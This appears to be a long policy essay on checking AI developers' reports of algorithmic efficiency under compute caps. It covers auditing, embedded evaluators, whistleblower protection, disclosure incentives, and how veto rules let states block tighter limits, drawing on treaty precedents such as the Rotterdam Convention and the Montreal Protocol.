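| Training compute of each model | Yes, for the AI Office on request | No | Not among the published commitments |
| Results on a test common to all developers | No | No | Not among the published commitments |
| Compute saved by new methods | No | No | Not among the published commitments |
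| Models used only internally | Mostly outside the Act | Summaries of catastrophic risks, for a state office | Not specified |
| Outside checks | The Commission can test models or appoint experts | Developers describe any use of outside evaluators | Each company hires an auditor |

The EU comes closest to requiring efficiency reports. Providers must document each general-purpose model's training compute, training time and main design choices. The Commission's 2025 guidelines accept an estimate of compute within 30 per cent of the true figure, which is accurate enough in most cases for deciding whether a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, but less useful for measuring efficiency. If a developer's estimate is 30 per cent too low for last year's model and 30 per cent too high for this year's, a nearly twofold efficiency gain would not show up in the estimates.

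The Commission can also ask for access to source code. Refusing an information request is an offence in itself, as Stan reported in August, and the rule applies wherever the company has its headquarters. But the Act gives the Commission these powers to check compliance and investigate systemic risks. A developer could argue that a survey of training efficiency for a threshold review serves neither purpose.

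California does not require AI developers to report how much compute they use, and each developer decides for itself whether it has passed 10^26 FLOP. An efficiency law could copy a useful secrecy rule from SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. Under that rule, a company may remove trade secrets from what it publishes if it explains the redaction in general terms and keeps the full text for five years.

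The duty to report efficiency should not begin only when a training run reaches 10^26 FLOP. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than that in a single run, so the most efficient developers might never have to report. A trigger based on research spending, like the $1 billion a year in Anthropic's June proposal, would avoid this problem.

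The White House accord is newer, and it is weaker because it is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish any work. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By the same date, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then.

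Some companies publish more than they have to. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. These figures would give reviewers useful background, but they don't show how much compute a new method saves.

### Repeating and comparing the measurements

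Replicating a small training run is cheap. A cluster of 16 H100 chips can perform 10^22 operations in a week, which costs about $6,700 at a rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour. Repeating all six runs in the invented report would cost about $95,000. Chips rarely run at full speed, and replicators would need extra runs to find good settings, so the total might be closer to $1 million. That is still small compared with the losses a wrong cap would cause for either the public or the developers.

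The cost of replication rises in proportion to the compute. Running both the baseline and the new method to the performance the baseline reaches with 10^24 FLOP would cost about $780,000, so a treaty body with a cap that low could check the efficiency gain at the cap itself, without extrapolating. At California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the baseline run alone would cost about $67 million. Developers wouldn't have done that run either, because nobody trains an enormous model with an obsolete method just for comparison. The objection that small results don't transfer to large runs is therefore much more serious for today's reporting thresholds than for a strict cap.

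Replicators who rerun a submitted method can catch a developer that has understated its efficiency gain, provided they may tune the settings themselves. Otherwise the developer could submit a good method with bad settings. Replicators can also catch exaggerated claims, such as a rival state's report of a 4-fold gain. Both checks require access to the method.

Comparing reports costs little more than a few analysts' salaries. Suppose two developers each train a model with 10^24 FLOP and report that efficiency has doubled, but one model performs as though it had been trained with three times the compute of the other. Better data could explain the difference, or one of the reports could be false. Inspectors can't determine which from the comparison alone, but they can use it to decide where to go first. Comparing reports won't reveal a method that every developer has and none reports.

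Inspectors will have to rely on company logs and cloud records for years to check the compute figures in a report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that tamper-resistant meters on chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough to be useful.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Someone working on site is more likely to find a method that the company left out. In his December reply to Pachocki, Kaplan proposed that outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's test the strongest unreleased models. He also argued, according to 机器之心, that a company could make a broad capability score look worse only by weakening its product or by lying, which auditors would more easily detect. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that neither OpenAI's essay on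 perplexity nor its later essay on shared limits includes such outside checks.

Anthropic and OpenAI have started to give outside evaluators access. METR, the nonprofit that estimated Anthropic's pace of research, has six employees working at Anthropic with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but thought they got less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised in September. OpenAI says the evaluators can see source code, training data and unfinished models when an evaluation needs them.

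That is most of what a person would need to check an efficiency report. But OpenAI's assessors instead examine whether models behave as intended and whether safeguards catch them when they don't. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also argues that tests of the final version, shortly before release, could not have caught incidents that arose much earlier in development. Evaluators who arrived that late would also miss the early signs of a new training method, which shows up in experiments and budgets long before it shows up in a product.

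Embedded evaluators could check a report against the company's budget for its next model, but six people can't follow every experiment at a company of thousands. A proposal for auditing how companies divide their compute could help them choose where to look. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) calls for each company to log every job on its chips and publish a summary every two weeks. The summary would describe perhaps 30 projects outside capabilities research, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used.

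If a company disguised work on a new training method as one of those other projects, and the work used 1 per cent of its compute, each summary would have about a 26 per cent chance of including it, and at least one summary in a year would almost certainly do so. At 5 per cent of the compute, the chance is about 79 per cent for each summary. The auditor would then have to recognise the work for what it was. Dean and Larsen think that with additional measures an audit could keep the error in the compute figures to about 6 per cent, even if the company tried to cheat, but they list ways to cheat, including using compute that isn't in the company's log.

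Embedding evaluators is the most expensive of these checks. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years building capacity for it, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The money also covers safety testing, so checking efficiency would be a small part of it. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and that nobody has settled how to fund them.

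### Employees who report a false figure

Protecting whistleblowers costs a government very little and can reveal a method that would not appear in any log. SB 53 would not help much as it stands. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they disclose catastrophic danger or breaches of that law. An engineer who knew that a new optimiser had halved training costs, and that the company had kept this from a state review, would probably not qualify on either count. If efficiency reports were mandatory, a false one would break the law, and California's general protection for employees who report illegal conduct should then apply.

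Financial rewards also seem to encourage whistleblowing. In "Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the cases in healthcare and 14 per cent in other industries. In healthcare, people who report fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers. Healthcare differs in other ways too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. A reward would have to be large to influence AI engineers, whose shares could be worth millions.

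Whistleblowers can't help when nobody in the company has measured the gain, which is the other reason for making developers run the tests.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best experimental evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from pollution control in India. Since a court order in 1996, plants in Gujarat with high pollution potential have had to commission a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat.

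For two years, 233 of the plants, chosen at random, operated under the new arrangement. Their auditors were also assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers from independent technical agencies remeasured about 20 per cent of the readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit on particulates, when the true share was 59 per cent. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it wasn't. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and they reported more truthfully when the plant wasn't their client.

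The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If pollution followed a bell curve, that would move a typical plant from the median of the old distribution to about the 42nd percentile. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, who had the most to fear from the regulator.

The researchers changed the assignment, the payment and the back-checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. "The Value of Regulatory Discretion" (2018), a later study by the same team, suggests that adding inspections is no substitute for these changes. At least doubling the rate of inspection uncovered more violations but hardly improved compliance, partly because the regulator's inspectors were already good at picking out the extreme polluters.

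The White House accord resembles the old arrangement in Gujarat because each company hires its own auditor. Even an honest auditor has a reason to be lenient if it wants the contract again next year, and a company can choose an auditor it expects to be lenient. The auditors won't necessarily lie, since organisations such as METR depend on their reputation, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially.

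Random assignment would do less in AI than it did in Gujarat, because the accord has only six companies, there are only a handful of qualified evaluators, and METR already works with two of the six. Gujarat's other changes would transfer well. Developers could pay a levy into a fund controlled by a review body. With so few companies, the body could also afford to have a second team replicate part of every efficiency report, whereas Gujarat could check only a fifth of its readings.

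### When silence counts against a developer

All of these checks depend on developers disclosing information. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why parties might do so voluntarily. If sellers can prove the quality of their products, buyers should assume the worst about any seller who offers no proof.

Suppose a developer's efficiency grew 2-fold, 3-fold, 4-fold or 5-fold over the year, and the reviewers consider each equally likely. The developer knows the true figure and wants the reviewers to believe the lowest one they will accept. If every developer stayed silent, the reviewers would assume the average, 3.5-fold, so a developer with a 2-fold gain would do better to prove it. Silence would then mean a gain of 3, 4 or 5, and the reviewers would assume 4. That would give a developer with a 3-fold gain a reason to prove it, after which the reviewers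 would assume 4.5 for those still silent, and a developer with a 4-fold gain would come forward too. In the end only developers with a 5-fold gain would stay silent, so the reviewers could infer that gain from silence.

People don't reason quite this far. In "Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?" (2021), Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested a disclosure game of this kind in a laboratory. Receivers were not suspicious enough when senders disclosed nothing, so senders with poor results often got away with staying silent. Receivers who learned the truth after each round did better, but a body that reviews a cap once a year has few chances to learn this way.

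A treaty could require reviewers to presume a high efficiency gain unless the developer proves a lower one, so that the outcome depends less on how suspicious the reviewers are. World Trade Organization rules on dumping, meaning exports sold at unfairly low prices, are similar. If a company withholds information, officials may rely on other available information, and the result may be worse for the company than if it had cooperated. The EU's AI Act also leaves it to the provider to show that a model above 10^25 FLOP poses no systemic risk. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reviews a treaty proposal by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil that goes further and would make developers supply "affirmative evidence of safety" before they proceed.

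The presumed efficiency gain has to be near the top of the plausible range to work. Ho and colleagues' fastest rate, a halving of compute requirements every 5 months, is a 5.3-fold gain a year and would lower a cap of 10^24 FLOP to 1.9 × 10^23. Developers with smaller gains would then have a reason to prove it. If reviewers instead presumed Ho and colleagues' central estimate of 2.8-fold, a developer with a 4-fold gain could say nothing and train at an effective level of 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

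A developer that wants a loose cap has to prove that it lacks a more efficient method than the one it reports. It can prove that it has a method by running it, but no training run can prove that it has nothing better. The sellers in Grossman's and Milgrom's models don't face this problem, because the good news they want to prove is something they have.

The most convincing evidence available of a developer's efficiency is the method it used for its own best models. A developer under a cap has every reason to use its most efficient method in its largest runs, and inspectors could read the code for those runs and have someone rerun the method. To hide a better method, the developer would have to leave it unused, so hiding would involve a sacrifice, as it did for factory managers in planned economies.

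Suppose a new method triples a developer's efficiency under a cap of 10^24 FLOP. If the developer uses it now, its effective compute is 3 × 10^24 FLOP this year and 10^24 next year, after the cap falls to offset the gain. If it instead uses a method that only doubles its efficiency and saves the better one for next year, its effective compute is 2 × 10^24 this year. The cap then falls only to 5 × 10^23, so the better method gives it 1.5 × 10^24 next year. By waiting, the developer loses 10^24 this year and gains 5 × 10^23 next year. Even if the ratio matters more than the absolute difference, the loss and the gain are both 1.5-fold, and a developer in a race would rather be ahead now.

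This works only if the reviewers look at every large run since the last review. If they examined a sample from a known month, the developer would wait until the month after. It also fails for a method that gives most of its benefit in work nobody counts as training, and for a developer that keeps its best model somewhere the inspectors don't know about.

A presumption can also be unfair. A small company might be unable to afford the tests, and an honest developer that had a 3-fold gain but couldn't meet the standard of proof would train at 57 per cent of the intended effective level. The review body could pay for a small company's tests, but an overly strict standard of proof would be harder to fix because the same standard would keep out dishonest developers.

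Finally, under a shared cap, one developer's refusal to cooperate penalises all the others. If nine developers prove 3-fold gains and a tenth refuses, applying the presumed 5.3-fold gain to the common cap would cut the nine honest developers' intended compute by 43 per cent. A developer with few chips might even refuse in order to hold back its rivals. The reviewers would do better to apply the presumption only to the developer that refuses, by giving it a lower cap of its own.

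### Trade secrets and the spread of methods

Developers object that an efficiency report would give away their discoveries. The objection has some merit, and Anthropic lists compute and training information as too commercially sensitive to publish. But OpenAI and Anthropic have since published their loss curves voluntarily, so at least some figures that companies once kept secret can be released without disaster.

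Regulators also handle secrets routinely. American pesticide makers must give the government their test data before they can sell a product. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that such data can be property, and that the government may owe compensation if it promises confidentiality and then discloses them. A company that submits data knowing they may become public has no such claim. A law on efficiency reports should therefore state from the start which figures the government will publish. Publishing the efficiency gain and keeping the method confidential seems reasonable, though competitors could infer from the gain that there was a method worth looking for.

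The other worry is safety. A report that explained how to train a model with a quarter of the compute would help anyone who stole it do the same, including people outside the treaty. A review body that collected such reports from every developer would hold the most valuable collection of AI secrets in the world. The risk has probably grown. backslashN noted that one plan for an international agreement had assumed that countries could safely publish algorithmic progress, because they would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit it. If frontier models now need less than 10^26 FLOP, unmonitored clusters may be closer to the size needed to exploit that progress.

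So the method should stay with the developer. The report would contain only the test results, and the replicators would visit the developer and rerun the method on its machines, or on sealed machines supplied by the review body. The developer could also file a cryptographic hash of the method's description, a short string of characters that anyone can compute from the document but that reveals nothing useful about it. If a dispute arose later, the developer would have to produce a document that matched the hash, which would prove what it knew when it filed the hash. Filing a hash takes almost no effort, but it only covers methods the developer chooses to file.

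This arrangement makes outside scrutiny harder because scientists who have not seen the method can't judge whether the replicators tested it properly. The terms of Apollo's work at OpenAI partly address this problem. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals limit what readers can conclude. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, so readers can draw their own conclusions.

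### States that refuse inspectors

A state might refuse to let anyone rerun its developers' methods. North Korea did something similar in 1993, when the International Atomic Energy Agency asked to inspect two suspected nuclear waste sites after finding that the country's account of how much plutonium it had separated did not match the samples. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency's board declared it in breach within weeks. The board's inference was sound, but it did not stop North Korea from testing a nuclear weapon in 2006.

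The United States and Britain made the opposite error with Iraq. Before the 2003 invasion, they treated its incomplete cooperation with inspectors as a sign that it was hiding chemical and biological weapons, but it had no stockpiles. American investigators later concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted Iran to think he might still have them. Grossman and Milgrom's argument assumes that the silent party wants inspectors to believe the good news, but Saddam was also concerned with what Iran believed. A state might likewise refuse inspectors because it wants rivals to overestimate its AI laboratories' progress, or because it fears that the inspectors are spies.

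When a state refuses inspection, it is better for a compute review to presume a large efficiency gain than to accuse the state, because nobody has to decide why it refused. The state gets a lower cap until it proves that it deserves a higher one, which is fair whether it is hiding a breakthrough or embarrassed by the lack of one. But a state that won't admit inspectors may not obey the lower cap either, and the other parties would then have to detect its training runs from chip sales, satellite images and electricity use.

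## How a few states can block a tighter limit

A state can admit every inspector and accept every measurement, and still keep a compute cap where it is by voting against a change. It can do this alone if it has a veto, or with others as part of a blocking coalition, which is a group with enough votes or vetoes to prevent a change but not enough to make one.

A state blocks a lower cap when it stops the other members from adopting a cap they still want, rather than persuading them not to want it. To tell the two apart, we can ask what the members would have decided if the objecting state could have spoken but not voted. Most objectors do some of both, because a state that intends to vote no also has a reason to dispute the estimate of algorithmic progress. But blocking doesn't require a false figure or a friendly expert, and independent replication can't prevent it, since the blocking state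 may agree with everything the replicators found.

### What happens if nobody decides

If a cap stays the same until members vote to change it, states can block a tighter one by withholding their votes. With efficiency tripling every year, an unchanged cap becomes 27 times looser in three years without a vote.

Suppose nine states have a treaty with a cap of 10^24 FLOP. State A has 36 per cent of their AI computing power, B has 24 per cent, C has 10 per cent, and D to I have 5 per cent each. A and B oppose any cut, while the other seven want a cut that fully offsets the efficiency gain. The table compares three voting rules. The third column is for a treaty in which the cap stays the same unless members vote to lower it. The last column is for one in which the cap falls threefold every year unless members vote, under the same rule, to stop it.

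| Rule for changing course | Fewest states that can block | Cap after three years if it stays put by default (FLOP) | Cap after three years if it falls by default (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 1 (any state) | 1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| Two-thirds of the states | 4 (any four) | 3.7 × 10^22 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| Double majority: two-thirds of the states, holding at least half the computing power | 2 (A and B) | 1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^22 |

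Under the two-thirds rule, A and B would need two more votes to block a cut. Under the double majority, they can block it alone, because the other seven states have only 40 per cent of the computing power. Weighting votes by computing power gives the most power to the states that the cap restricts most.

When the cap falls by default, A and B need at least six votes to stop it, or all nine under unanimity, and they have only two. They lose under every voting rule, even though their preferences and computing power have not changed.

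A state can also abuse this default. If efficiency grew more slowly than the schedule assumed, the cap would become too tight, and under unanimity a single state with few chips could refuse to loosen it. Basing the cap's rate of decline on a figure between the low and high estimates of efficiency growth would leave states less to gain from blocking a change in either direction.

The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed the effect of defaults in 1978, using school budgets in Oregon. If voters there rejected a budget, spending fell back to a level fixed by law, so a very low fallback could make them accept more spending than they wanted. The same reasoning suggests that a state that blocks a cut may later accept one as the cap erodes. Suppose B wants an effective limit of 3 × 10^24 FLOP and the others want 10^24. After one year, the unchanged cap matches B's preferred limit,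 so B vetoes any cut. After two years, the effective limit is 9 × 10^24, three times what B wants. B would then prefer any limit between 10^24 and 9 × 10^24 to leaving the cap alone, so the others could secure a limit just above 10^24. A state that wants no limit at all would keep vetoing.

Before 1995, a government that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling against it. The World Trade Organization reversed that default, so a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. But appointing appeal judges still required consensus, and the United States refused to approve new ones. Since December 2019, the appeals body has had too few judges to hear new cases, so a government that loses can stall a ruling by appealing it. If a compute treaty lowered its cap automatically, states that opposed the lower cap might similarly obstruct it by blocking the budget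 or the appointment of officials.

### Who would join a blocking coalition

States with leading developers have a reason to block a lower cap, since their companies train closest to the current one. But a leading state might also want a lower cap. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing AI, so a state that already had the strongest models could keep its lead while the lower cap held other states back.

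In that case, the objections would come from the states that are catching up. France and Germany have already sought a higher EU threshold to help their own firms. Finke assumes that American models stay about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, a gap small enough for each government to fear that a lower limit would leave it permanently in second place.

Other states may care little about the cap and vote with an ally in return for help on another issue. "How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?" (2006), by Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker, found that American aid to a country rose by 59 per cent when it held a temporary seat on the United Nations Security Council. The increase was larger in years when the Council made important decisions. This suggests that a temporary vote is worth money, though it doesn't prove that anyone bought one. In the nine-state example, A and B could seek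 their two extra votes from states that each have 5 per cent of the computing power and may care more about a loan or a trade deal than about the cap.

A state with no frontier developer of its own might also oppose a tighter cap because its businesses expect to buy better models from leading developers abroad.

### Two vetoes on the Executive Council

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, either the United States or China could veto a change to the cap in the Executive Council. These two countries have the most developers near the limit. Other parties could recommend amendments, but the Council would not have to adopt them, and those parties could join its discussions only if the Council chose them.

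The Council could expand, but each new member would bring another veto. If each member independently had a 90 per cent chance of supporting a particular cut, two members would both support it 81 per cent of the time. Five would all support it 59 per cent of the time, and ten only 35 per cent.

A member could also obstruct the technical body by blocking its budget or the appointment of its Director-General, since the Council has to agree on both. Removing a Director-General seems to require consensus too, so one who angered one government by proposing a lower cap would be safe while the other government approved, but would need both to agree to a second term. The Director-General can get around a veto temporarily by making emergency changes, which lapse after thirty days without the Council's approval. The draft leaves open whether the Director-General could then issue the same change again.

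By default, the draft bars new training methods from runs above 10^22 FLOP. Developers may use only approved techniques in these runs, and either Council member can veto an addition to the list. If inspectors could enforce this, the cap would erode much more slowly than 27-fold in three years. Each run also needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and either side may withhold it. A government that failed to get a lower cap could therefore gain some leverage by refusing to approve its rival's runs. But the rival could retaliate, and soon neither country might be able to train anything above 10^22 FLOP. Scher and colleagues might consider that outcome safe, but a government that expected it might never sign.

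Finke proposes a different default, in which an agreement limiting compute would end after five years unless the parties agreed on conditions for relaxing it or extended it by two years. If extending the agreement required everyone's consent, a single state that wanted the cap to end could block the extension. Finke suggests that a chosen subset of states could be enough to approve the move to the next phase. This would prevent a lone state from blocking that step, but everyone would have to accept the choice of subset.

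### Ten failures to list white asbestos

The Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals with 167 parties, shows how long a small group can hold out against expert advice. Once a chemical is listed, exporters must get the importing country's informed consent before shipping it, but the chemical is not banned. A committee of experts recommends chemicals for listing, and the parties then decide by consensus.

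The committee recommended listing chrysotile, or white asbestos, and in 2006 the parties agreed that it met the criteria, but they have still not listed it. The *Rotterdam Convention Primer 2023* (2023), by the campaign group International Ban Asbestos Secretariat, counts eight failed attempts before 2023, and two more have failed since. Six parties opposed the listing at the latest meeting, in May 2025, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025).

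Insurance Journal (2011) lists the objectors at that year's meeting, IndustriALL's *Rotterdam Convention discredited as chrysotile asbestos fails to be listed* lists those in 2017, and Kazan-Allen's *UN Convention Defiled* lists those in 2023. Some of these lists may be incomplete.

| Year | Objectors named |
|---|---|
| 2006 | Canada, India, Iran, Kyrgyzstan, Peru, Russia, Ukraine |
| 2011 | Canada, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Ukraine, Vietnam |
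| 2017 | India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Syria, Zimbabwe |
| 2023 | India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Russia, Zimbabwe |

Canada, once a major exporter, announced in 2012 that it would stop opposing the listing, but other objectors continued to block it. Under consensus, supporters have to win over every objector, and a new one can emerge at any meeting. Some objectors, such as India, bought asbestos rather than selling it, so a blocking coalition can include customers as well as producers.

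Supporters have also tried to change the voting rule. In 2017, 12 African countries proposed letting a three-quarters majority list a chemical when consensus failed (Chemistry World, *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention’s list of hazardous substances*). In 2023, 14 parties proposed a new annex for chemicals whose listing a few parties were blocking (Council of the EU, 2023). Only countries that accepted the annex would have had to follow the consent procedure for those chemicals.

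The convention requires consensus to list a chemical, but three-quarters of the parties can amend the treaty itself. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Be Aware of Toxic Chemicals in Everyday Life* (2023) describes a vote to add an annex by amendment. Russia twice challenged the decision to hold the vote, and each challenge needed its own secret ballot, so the process took hours. The annex won 92 of 132 votes, or 70 per cent, but needed 99. Forty parties had therefore stopped the others from adopting a procedure that would have applied to those forty only if they chose it.

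The parties also still haven't agreed on a general voting rule, so the one in their rules of procedure remains in square brackets. In 2023 the EU wanted the option of a three-quarters vote on important decisions, while China wanted to focus on more urgent matters (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2023). In 2025 the parties postponed the question until their next meeting.

Blocking states have also tried to keep the subject off the agenda. According to IndustriALL, a trade union federation, Russia argued in 2017 for taking chrysotile off the list of proposed chemicals. In 2025 Kazakhstan proposed dropping any item that the parties had failed to settle after three ordinary meetings, then withdrew the idea. That year a dispute within the Central and Eastern European group also left it without nominees for the expert committee, and too few parties were present to settle the matter by a vote. A compute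 treaty that relied on regional nominations for its review panel could face the same problem.

The blocking has spread beyond asbestos. At the 2025 meeting, the parties listed two chemicals and failed to agree on eight others that the committee had recommended, according to an EU document held by the Austrian Parliament. They will try again in Panama City, tentatively from 19 to 30 April 2027 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

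### Antarctic marine reserves

The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) also works by consensus. Its members, 26 nations and the European Union, promised in 2009 to create a system of marine reserves. They have created only two, according to Heath (2026) in *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*. Supporters scaled down their proposals in 2017 to win more votes (TRT World, *Another year, another failed Antarctic Ocean Commission meeting*), but China and Russia still blocked them. In 2022 the EU, the United States and 23 other nations supported the proposals (The Independent, *Russia, China block plans for Antarctic marine protections*), which appears to be every member except China and Russia.

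The latest meeting ended in Hobart on 30 October 2026 with no revised rules for krill fishing and, for the tenth year in a row, no new reserve. Heilprin (2026), in *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute*, attributes the stalemate to persistent divisions over conservation and commercial fishing. A campaign statement in Eco News' *The Tide Is Turning* (2026) was more hopeful, because members agreed to hold further talks before the 2027 meeting and China had proposed a reserve. The statement doesn't name this year's objectors. Walters (2026), in *China's Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name*, found that China was also seeking changes to the conservation rules that matched ones Russia had promoted. China's reserve proposal could be a compromise, or China could be using its veto to win new rules.

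States that block a measure have been persuaded before. Russia and China accepted the Ross Sea reserve in 2016, about four years after the United States and New Zealand proposed a joint plan. To win them over, supporters agreed that the reserve would expire after 35 years. A four-year delay may be tolerable for a fishery, but if algorithmic efficiency tripled annually, a fixed compute cap would become 81 times looser in that time.

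The Antarctic krill rules show how much depends on whether a rule lapses or stays in force when members cannot agree. One rule spread the catch across several areas so that fleets would not concentrate where penguins and whales feed. It had an expiry date, and in 2024 China and Russia blocked its renewal. The following season the catch reached the overall limit of 620,000 tonnes and the fishery closed early for the first time. Mongabay's *Antarctic conservation summit closes with stalemate on MPAs, krill fishing rules* (2025) describes that year's meeting as particularly tense, with some members pressing for more krill fishing.

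But the overall limit had no expiry date, so members who wanted to keep it could veto changes themselves. In 2025 they held off proposals to expand the fishery, according to Oceanographic's *Nations firm on Antarctic conservation but talks end in stalemate*. The consensus requirement that preserved this limit had also let the temporary rule lapse. A compute cap has no expiry date, but algorithmic progress loosens it anyway, so it behaves more like the temporary rule.

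### The Montreal Protocol

States sometimes agree in advance to be bound by tighter limits even if they vote against them. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets its parties "adjust" the timetable for any chemical it already covers. They first seek consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the parties voting can decide, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the developed countries that vote. The decision binds every party, normally six months after formal notice, and no parliament has to ratify it.

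The original text used a different double majority. The two-thirds had to represent at least half of the parties' consumption of the chemicals. This resembled the weighting by computing power in the nine-state example, and it gave the biggest consumers the most power to block. The parties agreed in 1990 to replace this rule.

Governments have used adjustments to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, to tighten limits quickly. In 1987 they planned to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 they decided to end it by 2000, and in 1992 developed countries brought their date forward to 1996. All of these decisions passed by consensus. The possibility of a vote may have helped, because a lone objector could not expect to block a decision by holding out. Three other factors were probably at least as important. Companies had found substitutes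 for CFCs, a fund paid developing countries' costs, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. A developer bound by a compute cap might have no substitute for the compute.

The power to adjust does not extend to new chemicals. Controlling one requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. A compute treaty could similarly let a qualified majority change the threshold but require ratification for new kinds of restriction.

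Exemptions weakened the phase-out of methyl bromide, a gas that farmers used to kill pests in soil. Developed countries had to stop most uses by 2005, but the parties could permit "critical" ones. The United States asked for large exemptions, mainly for crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. The parties couldn't agree in November 2003, so they held a special meeting the following March, which allowed the United States more than a third of its 1991 level for 2005. Without a decision there would have been no exemption, but the other governments gave way, possibly because they feared that the United States would otherwise break the limit.

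The critical-use exemptions needed regular renewal, and the American one had fallen below 1 per cent of the 1991 level by 2016. The treaty also exempted methyl bromide used to treat goods for quarantine, without a limit or an end date, and that use continues. In 2025 some parties to the Rotterdam Convention cited the quarantine use as a reason not to list the gas under that treaty, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's summary report.

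The draft compute treaty would allow similar exemptions. Its technical body could authorise training above the cap for safety evaluations, medicine, self-driving vehicles and other uses it considered safe, unless a Council member vetoed the authorisation. A state that couldn't stop a cut might ask for generous exemptions instead. The methyl bromide case suggests that every exemption should expire unless the members renew it.

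### Whether a veto keeps states in the agreement

Supporters of a veto argue that a treaty without one would lose the states it most needs. Scher and colleagues say that no AI agreement could work without the United States and China, and that powerful states will join only if joining serves their security and economic interests. MIRI adds that the Council might never have any members besides these two. Finke argues that states are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little control, especially if nobody can switch off their chips remotely.

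Requiring consent can also produce better compromises. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes Antarctic consensus-building as largely successful when governments looked for terms they could all accept. It criticises China and Russia for vetoing proposals without taking part in that process. The effect of a veto therefore depends on how states use it, which is a concern for a treaty between rivals.

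States sometimes leave a treaty body after losing a vote. In September 2018 the International Whaling Commission rejected Japan's proposal to resume commercial whaling by 41 votes to 27. Japan announced its withdrawal in December and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the following July. Norway had also opposed the ban but stayed in the Commission, because the treaty let it lodge an objection and keep whaling legally. A similar opt-out would defeat a compute cap if a state with leading developers used it.

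Outvoted states may also stay in an agreement and disobey it. In September 2015 EU governments voted to relocate asylum seekers among member states, over the objections of the Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia. None of the four left the Union, but the EU's highest court ruled in 2020 that the Czech Republic and Hungary, along with Poland, had failed to meet their obligations. No party left the Montreal Protocol in its first three decades, but its members never outvoted anyone on an adjustment, so we can't tell from its record what an outvoted state would have done.

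A veto can also drive states out of an agreement. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet missile defences, and neither side could amend it without the other's consent. In 2001 the United States wanted to build defences that the treaty prohibited, and Russia would not agree to set it aside. The United States gave notice that December and left in 2002. A state might likewise withdraw if its proposals to raise a compute cap were vetoed every time.

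These cases are too few and too different from one another to show whether majority voting makes states more likely to leave. States also choose which treaties to join, so those that accept majority voting may be the ones that expect to lose least from it.

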